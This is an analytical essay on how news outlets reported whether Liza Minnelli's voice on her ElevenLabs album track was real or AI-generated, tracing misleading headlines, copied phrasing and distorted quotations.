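Effingham Radio's account is too unreliable to count against Minnelli. The station says ElevenLabs wanted to show that its technology can generate "expressive singing voices" from broad stylistic cues. The company wrote nothing like this in its press release or blog announcement. Minnelli speaks on her track and Garfunkel reads on his, so neither would demonstrate synthetic singing well. The station also presents the album as a showcase for voice tools, but ElevenLabs was promoting a music generator. The writer seems to have known that a voice company had made an AI album with famous names on it, and to have guessed the rest.

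### What the press release left open

ElevenLabs wrote that each contributor had produced a track that "blends their signature sound with the capabilities of Eleven Music". For Minnelli, "signature sound" could mean a new recording of her voice or the output of a model built from her old recordings. The company's blog announcement instead used the phrase "signature voice, style, and musical instincts", which is no clearer. Both texts also list the human artists together with Kai and Angelbaby, the two "AI music artists", without explaining who or what performs on each track.

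Most of the confusion arose because the press release didn't mention a recording session. Consequence admitted that it didn't know. BroadwayWorld followed the press release closely, even repeating its description of Eleven Music as "a next-generation audio model", but added the phrase "authentic vocals" to its subheading and first paragraph.

Minnelli's publicist may have supplied the phrase, in which case her side was telling journalists that the voice was real before she posted about it. Or the writer may have inferred it from her remark about "using my voice". That would be a reasonable guess but not evidence, and it would weaken the argument that Minnelli's account was circulating before she had critics to answer. BroadwayWorld used the phrase again eight days later, still without a source, in *Liza Minnelli Responds to Backlash Over AI Use in New Song* (2026).

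### The soundalikes on other tracks

Consequence had a better reason for doubt than most, because Billboard had reported that some of the album's tracks used soundalikes of consenting celebrities. Of the 13 credited artists, Minnelli and Garfunkel have the voices a general audience is most likely to recognise, so readers who learned of the soundalikes would naturally think of them first.

But the famous voices may not have belonged to the credited artists. ElevenLabs already offered a catalogue of other people's voices for licensing, and a producer on the album could have used one. Billboard's description, as Consequence relays it, doesn't identify the tracks or the people, so it was only a reason to ask Minnelli about her track.

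Consequence also seems to have published before anyone there had heard the song, since it wondered in the future tense whether the voices "will be human, machine-assisted, or fully machine generated". Outlets that wrote a day or two later had Minnelli's answer.

### A company known for copying voices

The Star's story begins with Minnelli defending her decision "to use an AI voice-cloning company" on the song. That description is literally true, since ElevenLabs does clone voices, but misleading, because a reader who stops there will assume that the company cloned hers. The Star reports a few paragraphs later that, according to Minnelli, it didn't.

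The Independent gave its readers several other reasons to think of cloning. Its article ends with two earlier controversies about artificial performers. In one, the Australian radio station CADA had used ElevenLabs software to create a presenter called Thy, who was on air for six months. The article also mentions that Matthew McConaughey had applied the week before to trademark his catchphrase "alright, alright, alright" as protection against AI misuse. None of this bears on who is speaking on Minnelli's record, but it makes a fake voice seem normal for such a company to produce.

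Far Out cites a Deadline report that Minnelli came to trust ElevenLabs after the company cloned her mother's voice.

Mashable named Minnelli as one of the celebrities in ElevenLabs' marketplace of licensed voices before it described how the song sounds. The Independent also listed her there, in the same article that reported her statement that she would not let the company copy her voice. It didn't comment on the apparent contradiction, which gave readers who noticed it fair grounds for suspicion.

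Mashable's headline, "An AI Liza Minnelli is the star of the 'Eleven Album'", probably came from this association. The reviewer complained that the song "sounds absolutely nothing like Minnelli's body of work", but was referring to the genre, and did not report that ElevenLabs generated her voice. Most people would take "an AI Liza Minnelli" to mean an imitation of her, though it could be loose shorthand for "Minnelli, on an AI album".

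### Two meanings of "AI song"

The Daily Beast's headline used the phrase "AI Song", and the article explained that Minnelli had added vocal ad-libs to a generated arrangement. The Australian Women's Weekly's *Liza Minnelli releases her first new music in 13 years* credits the release to her "thanks to AI". Wide Open Country calls ElevenLabs "the organization that created the song", which omits her part in making it. All three phrases could equally fit a record with a human voice over generated music or one with no human performer.

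Minnelli's 1989 album *Results* is full of synthesizers and drum machines, but nobody who hears it called electronic music assumes that a machine is singing. People learned long ago that "electronic" describes the backing. "AI song" doesn't yet have a settled meaning, partly because music generators can produce the singer as well as the backing. The label is even harder to interpret on *The Eleven Album*, which puts Minnelli's track next to the work of virtual performers.

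Far Out's phrase "made entirely by AI" is misleading, because "entirely" excludes a human voice. The writer clearly believed there was one, since the article quotes Minnelli's denial at length. The writer probably used "track" to mean the backing, as people in dance music often do when they talk about a singer recording "over a track", but a general reader wouldn't know that.

### One post, many reports

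After Minnelli wrote on 21 January that the vocals were not AI, the coverage became much more consistent but not much better informed. Coleman had at least tried to reach ElevenLabs and Minnelli's representative. The other articles based on the post mostly just quoted it.

The reports differed in how far they trusted Minnelli. The Daily Beast was the most guarded, writing "Minnelli claims". Coleman distinguished the role AI had played from the one it "apparently" had not. EntertainmentNow wrote that she had "made it very clear", which is accurate about her tone but doesn't address whether she was right. DNA Magazine wrote that she had "confirmed" the voice was hers, and EDGE Media Network wrote that her statements were "directly countering misinformation". Someone reading these in order might think the evidence was getting stronger, but every writer had the same post.

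Some outlets also attributed more to Minnelli than she had written. The Daily Beast reported that she claimed nobody had used AI to "enhance" her vocals, but she didn't mention enhancement in her post. DoYouRemember reported that she emphasised recording every spoken word herself. She didn't mention recording either, though that is a natural reading of "The shout outs are all mine!" DNA Magazine wrote that "that is really her singing", although she only speaks.

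The context of her other statement, about using new tools "in service of expression", changed in a similar way. The Star says she told NBC News this when she "further defended" her decision, and EDGE dates it to 22 January. The same words are in ElevenLabs' press release of 21 January, so she had approved them before the public heard the song and can't have been replying to the backlash.

The two outlets also both describe Minnelli as "speaking various phrases over a techno beat", so one writer probably copied the other or both copied a third. EDGE cites E! News and KATV, an Arkansas television station, as confirming that the story was recent. Coverage by several outlets does show that the story is news, but it adds no evidence about the voice if they all got the story from Minnelli.

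The original accusations are hard to find. EDGE reported that trolls had accused Minnelli of voice cloning, and DNA Magazine reported that some listeners believed the song was a deepfake, but neither quotes anyone saying so. Minnelli didn't specify in her post what the trolls had written either. Given the headlines, some people surely suspected a clone, but it is unknown how many did or whether they had listened to the song.

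Soap Central's *The shout outs are all mine* distorted the post the most, by printing a reworded version inside quotation marks. Minnelli's "Hi Kids, I'm happy as a clam" became "Hello Children, I'm so happy that I'm giggling uncontrollably", and "Smart", her comment on McConaughey's investment, became "intelligent". The changes look like the result of software that swaps words for synonyms, or of translation into another language and back.

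Some of the changes in Soap Central's version alter Minnelli's meaning. "The shout outs are all mine!", her claim to the voice on the record, becomes "I get all the shout-outs!", which sounds like a boast about receiving praise. She said the single was coming out on ElevenLabs, a company that does amazing things, but in this version a techno giant "does incredible things with my first EDM single". Anyone quoting this version would omit her denial and suggest that the company had worked on her performance. Soap Central also printed the genuine wording of the denial, in the headline and once in the text, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch.

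Soap Central made a similar mistake about King Willonius, the comedian behind "BBL Drizzy". Entertainment Weekly had mentioned that he calls himself an "AI storyteller", but Soap Central, working from a New York Post article, listed him among the "AI-generated musicians" on the album.

### Fans and reviewers

Many of the fans quoted in the press believed Minnelli about the voice but were still unhappy. ReMIND Magazine's *Liza Minnelli Divides Fans With AI in Her First Song* quotes eight replies to her Instagram post, three friendly and five critical. One admirer thanked her "for using your voice and not AI". A critic wrote that "AI arrangements are also bad" and asked why Minnelli was replacing other artists with algorithms. Others asked why her team hadn't simply hired musicians.

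Her denial answered the charge that the voice was fake and drew attention to the generated music. One commenter quoted by Soap Central wrote, "Liza's actual voice? Probably. But the rest is drivel." The commenter also thought the song was nothing like Pet Shop Boys, a comparison Minnelli had invited by mentioning them.

These comments don't show which side was larger, because ReMIND's writer picked eight replies to illustrate a division and Soap Central's writer picked two supportive replies and a critical one. Gulf News' *Veteran star Liza Minnelli collaborates with AI for new track* also reported a backlash and a debate among fans. The singer Paula Abdul, the best-known person to reply, told Minnelli that she loved her and was happy for her. The part of her reply that ReMIND quotes doesn't mention the song or AI.

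Minnelli answered the criticism again about a week later. According to BroadwayWorld, she wrote that unkind people had used her choices against her all her life, and that the mean comments about her book and her music did hurt. She also told her followers, "You either support or troll. You can't do both". This was unfair to at least some of them. The comment about drivel also included the words "Love Liza. Hate this", and the person who wrote "Liza, your team has failed you" was blaming her team, not her. BroadwayWorld introduced the post as an explanation of how she created the song, but the passages it quotes are about her feelings and don't mention the recording.

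Mashable's reviewer was the harshest of the professional critics, calling Minnelli's song "not great!" The reviewer also called the tracks by Kai and KondZilla "painfully derivative" and admitted to finding AI music "quite soulless" in general. That prejudice matters, but it didn't decide every verdict. The reviewer thought Demitri Leiros's instrumental could pass for an ordinary film score, and that a listener would probably have no idea AI was involved. So Minnelli's track did badly even compared with others on the album.

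Mashable doubted how involved Minnelli was in the production, which is a different question from whether she spoke the lines. She could have recorded every word without ever meeting the producer. But under that headline, a reader could easily take the doubt to mean that she wasn't on the record at all.

The favourable coverage was mostly about Minnelli herself. DNA Magazine, which is aimed at gay readers, wrote "We love a legend who embraces the future" and praised her curiosity, but its only description of the music was "a heavy, synthesised beat". It also said she was "back on the charts", but there is no evidence for this. Gulf News called the comeback "bold". DoYouRemember came closest to praising the sound when it described a "striking contrast" between the modern production and her classic vocal presence. No critic seems to have published a detailed positive review of the track.

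### Correcting one sentence

Far Out's description of the song as "a dance track made entirely by AI" is short, memorable and easy to repeat, which makes it a good one to fix. "Entirely" has to go, because it contradicts Minnelli and Far Out's own next paragraph. "By AI" needs to apply only to the music, and to allow for the possibility that people reworked what the software produced. The claim about the voice needs Minnelli's name attached, since nobody independent has checked it. The corrected sentence is longer:

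"Kids, Wait Til You Hear This" is a dance track on which Liza Minnelli speaks a few lines over music generated at least partly with ElevenLabs' software. She says the voice is her own and not an AI copy.
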